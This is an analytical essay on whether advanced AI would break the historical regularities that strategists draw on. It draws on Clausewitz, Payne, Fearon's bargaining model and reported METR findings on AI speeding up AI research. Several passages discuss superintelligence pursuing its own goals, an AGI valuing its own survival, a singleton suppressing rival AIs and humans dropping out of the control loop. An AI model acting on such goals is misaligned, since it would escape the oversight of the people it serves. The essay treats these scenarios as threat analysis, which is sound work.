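# Would Transformative AI Make the History of War an Unreliable Guide?

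## What continuity means in the study of war, and what AI might break

Strategists and military historians learn about war mostly from past wars. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines more capable than people would make that history an unreliable guide, and that analysts should instead reason from scenarios in which people no longer direct war. Others reply that people predicted the same kind of break with the past for earlier inventions, including the bomber and the atomic bomb, and overstated it each time.

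The two camps disagree about historical continuity, the assumption that patterns found in past wars will hold well enough to guide judgement about future ones. The assumption is fairly modest. A naval planner who reads about the submarine campaigns of the world wars expects only some patterns from them to recur with other weapons, for instance that a country under blockade will reorganise its shipping.

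The opposite of continuity is a structural break, a statistical term for a point after which the process that produced past data no longer operates, so extrapolating from the data misleads. Suppose an outcome y has depended on a cause x by the rule y = a + bx, and at some date the rule becomes y = c + dx. An analyst who estimates a and b from the earlier data will misjudge later outcomes by (c − a) + (d − b)x. Another century of earlier data will not shrink that error, because it only makes the estimates of a and b more precise. A long record of war therefore does not protect a forecast against a break. To judge whether a break is coming, an analyst also has to know what produced the pattern and whether that cause will still be there.

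### Nature and character

Military writers distinguish between the nature and the character of war. Its nature is what they hold to be true of all wars, such as violence, chance and political purpose. Its character is how people fight in a given period, and everyone agrees that it changes. Most take the distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist. A Hoover Institution essay applies it to AI in the usual way, arguing that war stays political and violent while technology, law, culture and organisation keep reshaping how armies wage it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the Character of War*, Regens places AI in the same series of technologies as the tanks and aircraft of the First World War and the radar and aircraft carriers of the Second. When a change in technology, organisation or society makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete, it counts as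 a military revolution.

Writers disagree about whether AI could also change war's nature. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, warns that people may soon lose control of whole areas of military operations, but leaves open whether AI changes war's nature. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that war remains a human endeavour, full of chance and friction, whatever machines join the command loop. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, calls the belief in an unchanging nature an "article of faith" that has been tested repeatedly throughout history.

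Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that if war's nature changed, "war ceases to be war". On Gray's reading, the nature of war cannot change, more or less by definition. But a government also wants to know practical things, such as whether a rival could destroy its nuclear forces or how many years it has before a new weapon matters. Those answers could change completely even if war stayed as political and violent as ever.

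### Kinds of advanced AI

How much might change depends on which AI a writer has in mind. The broadest term is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition turns on effects, so a system can qualify without matching people across the board. Karnofsky listed three ways to do so:

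- AI does all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that transforms society.
- AI does the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or earned more than half its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI drives the transition itself.

The last route matters here because it involves military technology and doesn't require a machine with general abilities. But the standard for calling AI transformative is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI, found them all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed distinguishing levels of transformation.

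Two narrower terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe an AI's ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets a lower bar of human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people in ability as people are above field mice.

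The step from AGI to superintelligence could be slow. It could also come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because each system helps researchers build a better one, which helps more with the next. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could run through software, chip design and chip manufacturing capacity. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the effects of advanced AI, that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before they change anything.

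Speed matters to strategists because it determines how long rivals have to catch up. If they have too little time, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. An intelligence explosion would not guarantee this advantage, since spies might steal the leading system, for example. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a cost competitive with other means, and might sometimes fail.

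### Five regularities

"The lessons of history" is too broad to test against all this at once, so this report splits it into five regularities of war, each of which could fail without the others. The selection and names are the report's own, and another author might well divide the debate differently.

Political purpose comes first because communities fight for political ends, and those ends shape when they stop. Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866 over which of them would lead Germany, and made peace within weeks once Austria gave way.

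The next regularity is counteraction. Opponents adapt, so advantages decay. In July 1943 British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that blinded German radar, and within weeks German night fighters had switched to tactics that relied less on radar.

Militaries also take decades to turn a technology into power, because they have to build new units, train people and persuade officers whose careers rest on the old way of fighting. The Royal Navy commissioned a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but carriers did not replace battleships at the centre of naval war until the Pacific campaigns of 1941 and 1942. AI may spread slowly too if it is a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, improves over time and finds uses across the whole economy. There are already signs of this. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and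 Giordano, 2026) reports a complaint by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that his department has historically under-deployed AI. Michael wants to integrate it quickly and everywhere, which will test whether determined officials can shorten the delay.

Mutual nuclear vulnerability is much more recent than the other regularities. No nuclear power can safely disarm another, because each major one has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but its leaders still could not count on destroying all the Soviet weapons in a first strike. Today, retaliatory weapons are largely on submarines and mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues describe a worry that advanced AI could find and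 destroy these weapons, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Fearon's reply relies on counteraction, so these two regularities are not fully independent.

Material limits are the last of the five. Power rests on people, industry and resources that grow slowly. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the Second World War, but lacked the fuel and trained pilots to make full use of them. AI would probably loosen these limits unevenly. Software can copy itself, so a shortage of skilled staff might disappear long before a shortage of steel or electricity. AI also has material limits of its own. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is one reason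 Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a war over the island more likely.

When one regularity fails, other patterns from the past may matter more. If one country overcame material limits first and its economy began to grow many times faster than its neighbour's, the neighbour would face a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. Analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and Rendall and colleagues point out that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They doubt that AI would lead to such a war, partly because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Even so, a strategist in the neighbouring country would have good reason to study the history of war, even though past economic growth would no longer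 be a useful guide.

### Three stages

A claim that AI will or will not break one of these regularities should also specify which stage of AI it refers to. The debate conflates three stages, and the division is again this reference's own. In the first, AI is a tool that people direct. It sorts intelligence or steers a drone, and officers decide what to do with it. In the second, AGI might run forces on a state's behalf, with people setting the aims and machines planning and commanding. In the third, superintelligence pursues its own goals. Post-human scenarios, which describe futures where machines rather than people make the decisions that matter in war, are usually set in this third stage.

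CNAS instead divides the future into four phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. These phases depend on who has the technology, while the three stages depend on who makes the decisions. CNAS warns that its phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or unseen, and so might the stages. One function can also be automated before the others. The Soviet Union had nothing close to AGI, yet Rendall and colleagues mention its "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

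A regularity can survive one stage of AI development and fail at the next because each stage removes different causes. For example, militaries adopt new technology slowly because of how they train people, manage careers and buy equipment. An AI tool leaves these causes in place. An AGI that could write doctrine, run exercises and staff headquarters would remove many of them, though factories would still need time to build weapons.

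War's political purpose, by contrast, comes from the community whose aims direct the fighting. War could keep that purpose even if machines replaced all human generals, as long as the machines served a state. It would lose it if a superintelligence fought for ends that no community holds. Rendall and colleagues think the greater danger is that such a machine would harm people without hating them, as a by-product of, for instance, consuming resources they need.

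The regularities do not fail in any fixed order. A narrow system that only tracked submarines might undermine mutual nuclear vulnerability, which looks like the sturdiest of them, even while people still made every decision. Material limits might survive even a superintelligence, since it would still need power stations and chips. It is harder to say whether counteraction would survive. People might be unable to adapt to an opponent so much more intelligent than they are, but two rival superintelligences might adapt to each other very well. Rendall and colleagues also describe a familiar trap between people and machines, in which both sides would rather cooperate but each has a reason to strike because it fears the other will strike first. They acknowledge how little anyone can know here, comparing people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas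 pondering how humans might defeat them.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, though not dependably. In May 2026 figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, the best public systems succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). Developers were also using AI to build AI. In September the developer Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the document, it was less sure and allowed that the true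 figure might exceed two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR then spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

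METR's result weakens the earlier finding of no sustained doubling but does not quite overturn it, since the interval includes values well below two. Outsiders cannot check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as they disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* lists further reservations of METR's: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate could also prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR's evaluators saw signs of that, but they also judged that AI could not yet make "highly significant and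 fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, in a passage quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion may therefore have begun, but only at one company and on tasks that are easy to score, with people still directing the work.

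## Theory: does war stay the same if machines decide?

Clausewitz, who had fought against Napoleon, wrote his main work, *On War* (1832), about people fighting under human commanders, so he had little reason to ask which parts of his theory depended on human minds. The question matters if machines might one day command, because those parts could fail while the others hold.

### Clausewitz's account

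Clausewitz began his account of war with a duel between two wrestlers. Each tries to throw the other, and neither can choose alone how hard to struggle, because each has to match the other. War is the same contest on a larger scale, an act of violence to force an opponent to do our will. By this logic alone, escalation has no limit, because each side has a reason to use more force than the other and has to fear defeat for as long as the enemy can still fight.

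Real wars usually stop well short of that, and Clausewitz's main explanation was policy. Governments fight for a particular aim, and the value they put on it limits what they will sacrifice. In 1905 Russia still had a large army facing the Japanese in Manchuria, but a revolution was under way at home, and the tsar's government decided the territory was not worth another campaign.

Clausewitz also described a trinity of forces that act on every war. Hoffman, in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017), lists them as hatred and enmity, which are irrational; chance, along with the commander's talent for coping with it; and the subordination of war to policy, which is rational. Clausewitz linked them mainly with the people, the army and the government, though Hoffman treats that link as secondary. The three forces have no fixed relationship. Clausewitz compared his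 theory to an object hanging between three magnets, and a theorist who assumes that policy is always the strongest will be wrong about some wars.

The last piece is friction, everything that makes a simple plan hard to carry out. Compagnoni traces it to danger, exertion, lack of knowledge and bad luck. Since nobody can calculate all of these in advance, Clausewitz wanted commanders with *coup d'oeil*, the ability to grasp quickly what most people would see only after long study.

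### What would survive without people

The duel and counteraction both need only two opponents with conflicting aims, each able to hurt the other. But in counteraction, one opponent may not be clever enough to keep countering the other's moves.

Computers could not remove all chance from war, however good they were. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and a submarine can patrol only one of them. If the convoy follows any rule that the submarine's commander can work out, the submarine will be waiting. The best policy for each side is to toss a coin, and the submarine then finds the convoy half the time. Two machines that calculated perfectly would also choose at random, so they could work out the exact odds but could not predict whether the submarine would find the convoy.

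Some of the friction in war comes from danger and exhaustion, which wear people down but would not affect a machine commander. Friction from ignorance and bad luck would remain, and Hoffman identifies some new sources, such as mechanical failure, algorithms that degrade, and systems that learn something their designers did not intend.

Some of Clausewitz's explanations mix human causes with others. He attributed the long periods when armies stand still during a campaign to fear and indecision, poor knowledge of the enemy, and the strength of the defence, which can leave both sides too weak to attack. Machine commanders would remove the fear and perhaps some of the ignorance. These lulls have often given diplomats time to talk, and a government that counted on them might not get them.

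Of the elements Clausewitz saw in war, hatred is the most obviously tied to people. But as long as machines fight on behalf of a population, its anger can still affect what the government demands of them. Clausewitz thought policy belonged to a political community, so the purpose of a machine fighting for itself would not be political.

### Payne: strategy as evolved psychology

Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, thinks the human mind is essential to war. By 2016 he and a co-author had reviewed the psychology behind strategy and predicted that even AI limited to narrow tasks would soon upset the balance of power. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that only evolved minds, with bodies and cultures, have made strategy so far. Gunpowder, steam and tanks changed how those minds fought. Nuclear weapons changed much more, and he accepts that they required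 new thinking about threats and retaliation, but frightened people still had to guess at each other's intentions. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders felt their way forward in confusion and ignored the game theory that some strategists had recommended. A chapter title in his book of the same year, *Strategy, evolution, and war*, is "Nuclear weapons are not psychologically revolutionary". AI could be, he argues, because it could replace the minds that make strategy.

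Payne and Gray both risk winning the argument by definition. The Scholar's Stage's *Psychology Makes the Strategist*, a review of Payne's work, sums up his reasoning as "strategic decision making is human decision making". If strategy is human by definition, a machine strategist automatically changes its essence, just as Gray's reading of "war" guarantees that war's nature never changes. Payne's argument is more interesting where he predicts that something would go differently.

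Payne expects AI to favour attack. People value what they hold above what they might gain, and they gamble more when they are losing. He thinks this is part of why Clausewitz found defence to be the stronger form of war. A machine without this bias would not fight harder for its own side's ground, and at machine speed the attacker's first move might be overwhelming. This prediction seems too strong, because Clausewitz also credited the defender with terrain and time, and a minefield would still help a defender that lacked the bias.

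Payne also expects small differences in quality to matter more. A crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a superpower, but he thinks the best military algorithm might comprehensively defeat the second best. If so, counteraction would be difficult, since the loser would have little time to adapt. He adds that no government would know beforehand whose algorithm was best, so governments could easily bluff or miscalculate.

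Payne's most important prediction is about aims. People often do not know what they want from a war, or how badly they want it, until the fighting starts. They may come to care about a place they had barely heard of after an insult to national prestige, or stop caring as casualties mount. A machine following instructions from the first day might go on escalating for something its government no longer wants. Payne asks whether it should act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. It could attack quite different targets depending on the answer. He writes that the danger lies in the gap between how AI solves a problem and how the humans in charge of it would solve it if they had the same speed and intelligence.

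This claim concerns the second of the three stages, in which AGI runs forces for a state. Even if the machine tried to obey, war could stop serving its political purpose, because the people who suffer its losses might not be able to change the orders in time, as Clausewitz's theory assumes they can. Payne thinks a weaker version of the problem arises with the narrow systems of the first stage, whenever they act faster than people can follow.

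Reviewers have complained that the evidence in Payne's book is thin. Shaffer, in Joint Force Quarterly, calls it "highly speculative" and warns that readers who want empirical research will be disappointed. A bigger problem is that AI has changed since Payne wrote it. The leading examples in 2018 were game-playing programs, which learned by maximizing a score and made moves that looked inhuman. Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up human habits of argument, including biases. A model trained on thousands of memoirs and diplomatic histories may act as if prestige matters to it. Payne allowed for this when he wrote that designers might give a machine some facsimile of human motives. He treated it as one possibility among several, but it now looks like the usual starting point. Developers then train these models with rewards for success, which could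 pull them away from human habits. Payne has since run language models through simulated nuclear crises, which a later section covers.

### If people stay in charge

Hoffman, a former Marine infantry officer at the US National Defense University, often argues for continuity, and he concludes that war will remain politically directed violence full of friction. But he concedes that autonomous weapons would disturb every part of the trinity. Governments could use AI to inflame or calm a population through social media. Robot armies would weaken the public's tie to its soldiers, which could make small wars easier to start and long ones easier to sustain. Commanders would suffer less from fatigue, but a corrupted database could mislead a whole headquarters. Speed worries him most. He asks whether political direction would pass to machines if decisions had to be made in microseconds, and whether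 that would change war's nature or only its conduct.

Hoffman's solution is to treat change in war's nature as a matter of degree. He draws on the Clausewitz scholar Antulio Echevarria, who argues that new weapons can raise or lower the amount of violence or uncertainty in war without eliminating either. This is a sensible reading of Clausewitz, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because political direction could shrink to almost nothing and still count as present.

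His firmest claim is that war will remain an instrument of policy "as long as humans are responsible for directing war", writing the code and maintaining the machines. That covers the first stage and perhaps part of the second, if a government that only sets the aims is still directing the war. It doesn't cover the third. He also thought that "deep-learning AI" was at least a decade from becoming a reality, but within six years the public was using language models built on deep learning. That mistake about timing doesn't affect his conclusion, which depends on who is directing the war.

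Alloui-Cros (2022) answers no in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* He points out that automation is old, since a landmine also works without an operator, and that weapons have been acting faster and from further away since the javelin. AI on the battlefield continues the trend. It can also help a strategist think. Chess players learned new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and in a 2005 tournament two amateurs working with chess engines beat grandmasters who also had engines. He quotes Payne's sentence about the gap between machine and human solutions but draws a milder lesson, that a strategist who knows about the gap can treat the machine's ideas as suggestions.

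The chess example is out of date. Human partners improved the play of the engines of 2005, but today's engines are so much stronger than any person that a partner who overrules them will usually make the play worse. If military command went the same way, officers would keep the formal right to reject the machine's advice but learn not to use it.

Alloui-Cros also relies on a trade-off between breadth and accuracy. Narrow systems are rigid, so an enemy can learn to predict them, and he argues that making them more flexible also makes them worse at each task. Language models have weakened that premise considerably, since one model can now translate, write code and summarise intelligence reports better than many older programs that did only one of these. He also argues that AI cannot understand dissent or the will to resist, and that war belongs to the heart. That may well be right about what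 war means to people. But a machine would not need to feel the will to resist to estimate when an enemy will give up, and it could defeat a country without understanding why anyone would defend it.

Freedman (2023), a British historian of strategy, starts from a more promising idea in an essay also called *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* He says that AI's military effect depends on the character of warfare as a "violent duel" as much as on the quality of the AI. The enemy also has computers, and can feed yours bad data. Freedman is writing mainly about AI as a tool, which he expects to do well on narrow problems with plenty of data, and he notes that only a few countries and organisations can afford the chips that large language models require. But unlike an appeal to the human heart, the idea of a duel could apply beyond the first stage, to any two opponents, as long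 as neither is so far ahead that the other cannot hit back.

### Can machines learn to command?

Some sceptics think the later stages will not arrive at all, because machine learning is the wrong kind of reasoning for war. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that command in war requires abduction, which means finding the explanation that best fits a puzzling fact. They argue that machine learning can only do induction, which means drawing a general rule from many examples, and that more data or computing power will not change this. General Gallieni, the governor of Paris, used abduction in September 1914, when French airmen reported that the German army nearest the city had turned south-east and he concluded that it was exposing its flank.

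They collect examples of machine brittleness. In 2023 an amateur Go player repeatedly beat one of the best programs with a tactic that a good human opponent would have noticed. They also cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's observation that a simple threat fooled the AI in a series of simulated dogfights because it had grown too used to complicated ones. These cases support counteraction, since they show people finding weaknesses in a stronger opponent. In the Go case, though, another computer program found the weakness first, and the player learned it from that program.

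Hunter and Bowen also appeal to undecidability, the existence of problems that no procedure can solve in every instance. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems, and complain that Payne's 2021 book *I, Warbot* does not deal with them. But human generals have no procedure that solves every instance either. Both humans and machines have to settle for answers that are good enough, and the proof does not show which will find better ones.

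Hunter and Bowen did not claim to cover AGI. In a note they say that general AI exists only in science fiction and that, according to a former insider, no known research programme could lead to it. OpenAI had named AGI as its goal in 2018, so at least one programme hoped to reach it. What language models can now do is a stronger objection to Hunter and Bowen's argument. Debugging a program that has crashed involves thinking of a cause that would explain the crash, then checking it. That is abduction in the ordinary sense, and it is a routine part of the long software tasks that METR found the best systems completing about half the time. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* still applies the older argument to generative AI, calling the models' outputs "probabilistic pattern responses" and insisting that command genius is uniquely human. But describing how the models produce an answer does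 not settle whether the answer is a good explanation.

The sceptics' claim that machines cannot do this kind of reasoning at all has become hard to defend, but their argument that nobody should yet trust machines with it in war still looks reasonable. A programmer's AI can rerun the code and find out within seconds whether its guess was right, whereas a commander cannot replay the battle and faces an enemy who is trying to plant the wrong explanation. Being right half the time is also a poor success rate for an army.

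Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay offer an economic argument that does not assume machines are bad at anything. Their 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, opens with Clausewitz's warning that a commander can never rely on a model, because talent and genius operate outside the rules. Their 2022 paper, *Prediction and Judgment*, explains why this warning should matter more as AI improves. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their view of a decision as having four components, which are data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. When one component becomes easier to get, people use more of it and need more of what goes with it, as cheap cars increased the demand for petrol. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and that both may be missing in war.

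Deciding whether to fire takes judgement as well as prediction. Suppose a camera picks out a vehicle that is a missile launcher with probability p. Let B be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting something else, such as a bus. On these numbers alone, an officer should fire if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C/(B + C). AI can estimate p from the image, but not B and C, which express how much a government cares about launchers and buses. If hitting a bus is nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the officer should wait until p exceeds 0.9. An army that used to examine ten vehicles a day and now examines ten thousand has to set B and C for far more situations, including some that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

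The paper's abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), predicts that armies that adopt AI will become more complex and that enemies will attack their data and judgement. It predicts friction and controversy rather than fast robotic wars. The US Army still receives similar advice. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI spreads thinking across a network of people and machines. According to the foreword, replacing military judgement with faster computation will not give an advantage. A note adds that its text was created with AI assistance.

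All this fits the first stage well, but "judgement" covers two things. One is working out what a government would want in a case it never considered. Language models are getting better at that, since it is a prediction about people. The other is the authority to decide what to want. If machines can also supply the first kind easily, armies will need fewer staff officers for it, and AI will reduce the demand for that kind of human judgement instead of raising it. The second kind would stay important as long as machines serve a state, because somebody has to choose the war's aims. That is a much smaller role for people than Goldfarb and Lindsay describe. It is still enough to preserve political purpose if the machines pursue those aims faithfully, which is the condition Payne worries about.

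### Machines as belligerents

Compagnoni is one of the few writers on Clausewitz to go beyond this point. In a reply to Alloui-Cros, he accepts Alloui-Cros's argument for existing AI but asks about an AGI that is conscious and far more intelligent than people. He draws on the mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea of a singularity, a moment after which the past no longer helps anyone understand the future. Some people conclude that studying what comes next is pointless because it will kill us. Compagnoni answers that if the future is unknowable, nobody can know that it will kill us, and that Vinge himself expected to see symptoms as the moment approached.

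Compagnoni's best-known scenario is "war by algebra". Clausewitz used the phrase for a contest that the two sides settle by comparing their strengths, and he thought human passion made it impossible. Two perfectly rational AGI commanders might manage it by calculating who would win, after which each would destroy the resources it would have lost. Compagnoni and Alloui-Cros both refer to a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then kill the citizens who "died" in it. Alloui-Cros takes the episode as a warning that a painless war never ends.

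The algebra is harder than it sounds. The convoy and the submarine could agree on the odds and still have good reason to play the game, since each might get lucky. Each commander would also want to hide its strengths, which would make the other's calculations less accurate. It is also unclear why the loser would blow up its own tanks instead of waiting to see whether the winner was serious. Compagnoni accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible, because small errors about a complex system grow, but he still expects an AGI to face almost no friction compared with people.

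Compagnoni also separates two dangers that people often confuse. In one, a conscious AGI controls its own forces and can choose to hold back. In the other, people control a superintelligence that is not aware of what it is doing. If each side knows that the other's machine will attack relentlessly, each has to prepare to do the same, and programmed limits may be the only policy left after the first shot. The second danger does not require machines to rebel or be conscious, and it seems more urgent. Consciousness may matter less than he supposes, since a chess program can pursue checkmate and win without, as far as anyone can tell, being aware of anything.

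He reaches the unexpected conclusion that, of the trinity's three elements, passion could last, while chance might nearly vanish for a superintelligence and policy might weaken. An AGI that put a very high value on its own survival might live in something like constant fear and see any human activity as hostile.

Ben Zweibelson, a US military theorist, focuses more on why armed forces avoid the subject than on revising Clausewitz. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), he argues that military organisations see the world through categories from their own past and picture the next war as the last one with better equipment. In 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, the US Army was still recommending horse cavalry, even against tanks. He thinks the deeper problem is that soldiers treat their idea of war as a timeless truth, when it is a shared human invention, like money. An intelligence that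 did not share the idea might replace it with something we could not understand.

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) mainly considers a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker able to solve every major problem of global coordination. The atomic bomb gave its owner terrible power but was still a tool, which a superintelligent singleton would not be. On the way to such a singleton, people are at first "in the loop" and approve each action, later "on the loop" and only supervise, and eventually off it because they are too slow. Earlier military revolutions, however violent, kept people in charge. Zweibelson suspects that this one may be the last that people start.

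Zweibelson is right that institutions cling to old ideas, but his evidence that the past misleads soldiers itself comes from the past. His cavalry story is a case of slow adoption, one of the regularities that AI might break. He also cites a 1903 *New York Times* article that put powered flight ten million years away, weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The article shows that confident sceptics can be badly wrong, but not that they are wrong this time, and nobody collects the equally confident predictions of revolutions that never came. In 2023 Zweibelson thought that general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. His later work includes a scenario of future war, which belongs with the scenarios discussed below.

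Clausewitz's duel needs two sides, so a singleton that controlled everything would end war without changing its nature, much as kings ended private wars between barons once they were strong enough to stop them. The older theory would still be very useful for understanding the race to get there, because at least two opponents would fear each other until it was over. Zweibelson expects the first superintelligence to try to stop any rival from appearing, and its rivals' governments would see that coming.

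### Would it still be war?

Those who think war's nature never changes can still reply with Gray's definition. If machines fought for ends that no human community holds, the result would not be war, so the theory would still hold. Compagnoni partly agrees. If an AI turns violent without a freely chosen purpose, he calls the violence an "unnatural disaster". He says an AGI would not make war on us, just as we do not make war on apes or cats. Fighting between societies of AGIs, which he calls "AGI-war", would need its own theory.

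Narrowing or stretching a definition can be legitimate. In 1991 the historian Martin van Creveld argued that Clausewitz's trinity, which he took to be people, army and government, did not fit guerrillas and militias, who often lack that division. Clausewitz's defenders replied that the real trinity was passion, chance and reason, and that guerrillas have all three. The reply was worth making because it still implied things about guerrillas that could have turned out false, such as that they would fight for political ends and might settle if they achieved them.

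Declaring that a conflict with machines is not war doesn't help predict how the machines will behave. A defence minister would still need to know whether the attacker will stop when its losses get too high, or whether it fears retaliation. The declaration also supports the view that AI would bring a structural break. If Clausewitz's account holds for every war but this conflict is not a war, then his account is no guide to it, and the minister faces a structural break whatever the conflict is called.

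The new word might still be useful as a warning to analysts not to assume hatred, exhaustion, wounded pride or a public that can grow tired of the fighting. They could keep the example of the convoy and the submarine, because the logic of two opponents with conflicting aims applies whatever the opponents are made of. But that logic offers a good deal less than Clausewitz did. It doesn't show what a machine would value or how much it would sacrifice, and without knowing that, it is hard to say when such a conflict would stop.

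## Models of bargaining and deterrence applied to AGI

Clausewitz's duel shows how two opponents drive each other on once they are fighting, but not why they fight when they could make a deal. The political scientist James Fearon addressed that question in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He began with the puzzle that governments go to war even though war kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides should be better off if they agree beforehand on roughly the settlement a war would have produced.

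Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses worth *a* to the first state and *b* to the second. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the first state and 1 − *p* − *b* to the second. Both states would prefer any deal that gives the first a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. If *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Since war always causes losses, such deals always exist, so an explanation of a war has to include why the two governments did not agree to one.

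Fearon found two explanations convincing. One is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and it often has reasons to bluff or hide what it has. In 1904 Russian ministers badly underestimated Japan, and the Japanese could hardly correct them without giving away their planned surprise attack on Port Arthur. The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger cannot prove that it will keep its word. Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but he thought governments could usually find a way to compensate the loser.

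The bargaining model of war does not require human leaders. It assumes that each side prefers some outcomes to others, loses something by fighting, and can compare a war with a deal. Anger and prestige matter only if they change the values in that comparison. The model could therefore still work if AGI ran a state's forces, and perhaps even if a superintelligence pursued its own goals, a case in which much of Clausewitz's theory would be doubtful. But the model cannot be used to predict what a machine would want.

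AI could affect both causes of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals could easily disagree about who is stronger. One side might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. But they think AGI could help governments monitor arms control agreements or give them new ways to bind themselves to a promise.

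### Sudden and gradual decline

An invented example shows why the speed of AI progress could matter so much. Two states divide the revenue of a disputed province, which is 1 each period. Both value income next period at 0.9 of income now, so the revenue stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province for good. One state is in decline. It would win a war now with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

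Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.2 next period and stay there. Its rival could then get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, and would not settle for less. The declining state would therefore get at most 3 from then on, whatever the rival promises today. The rival's best offer is all of this period's revenue plus the discounted 3, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The declining state can get 4 by fighting now, so it fights. The war destroys 2 that the states could have shared, even though they know everything about each other.

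If the same decline takes three periods, with the chance of winning falling to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2, we can find the declining state's best offer today by working backwards. Once the chance is 0.2, the state can expect at most 3. One period earlier it can get 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and one period before that, 1 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.33. Its best offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 4.33, or about 4.9. Peace holds because this is more than the 4 it expects from war, and the rival also prefers these terms to war at every step.

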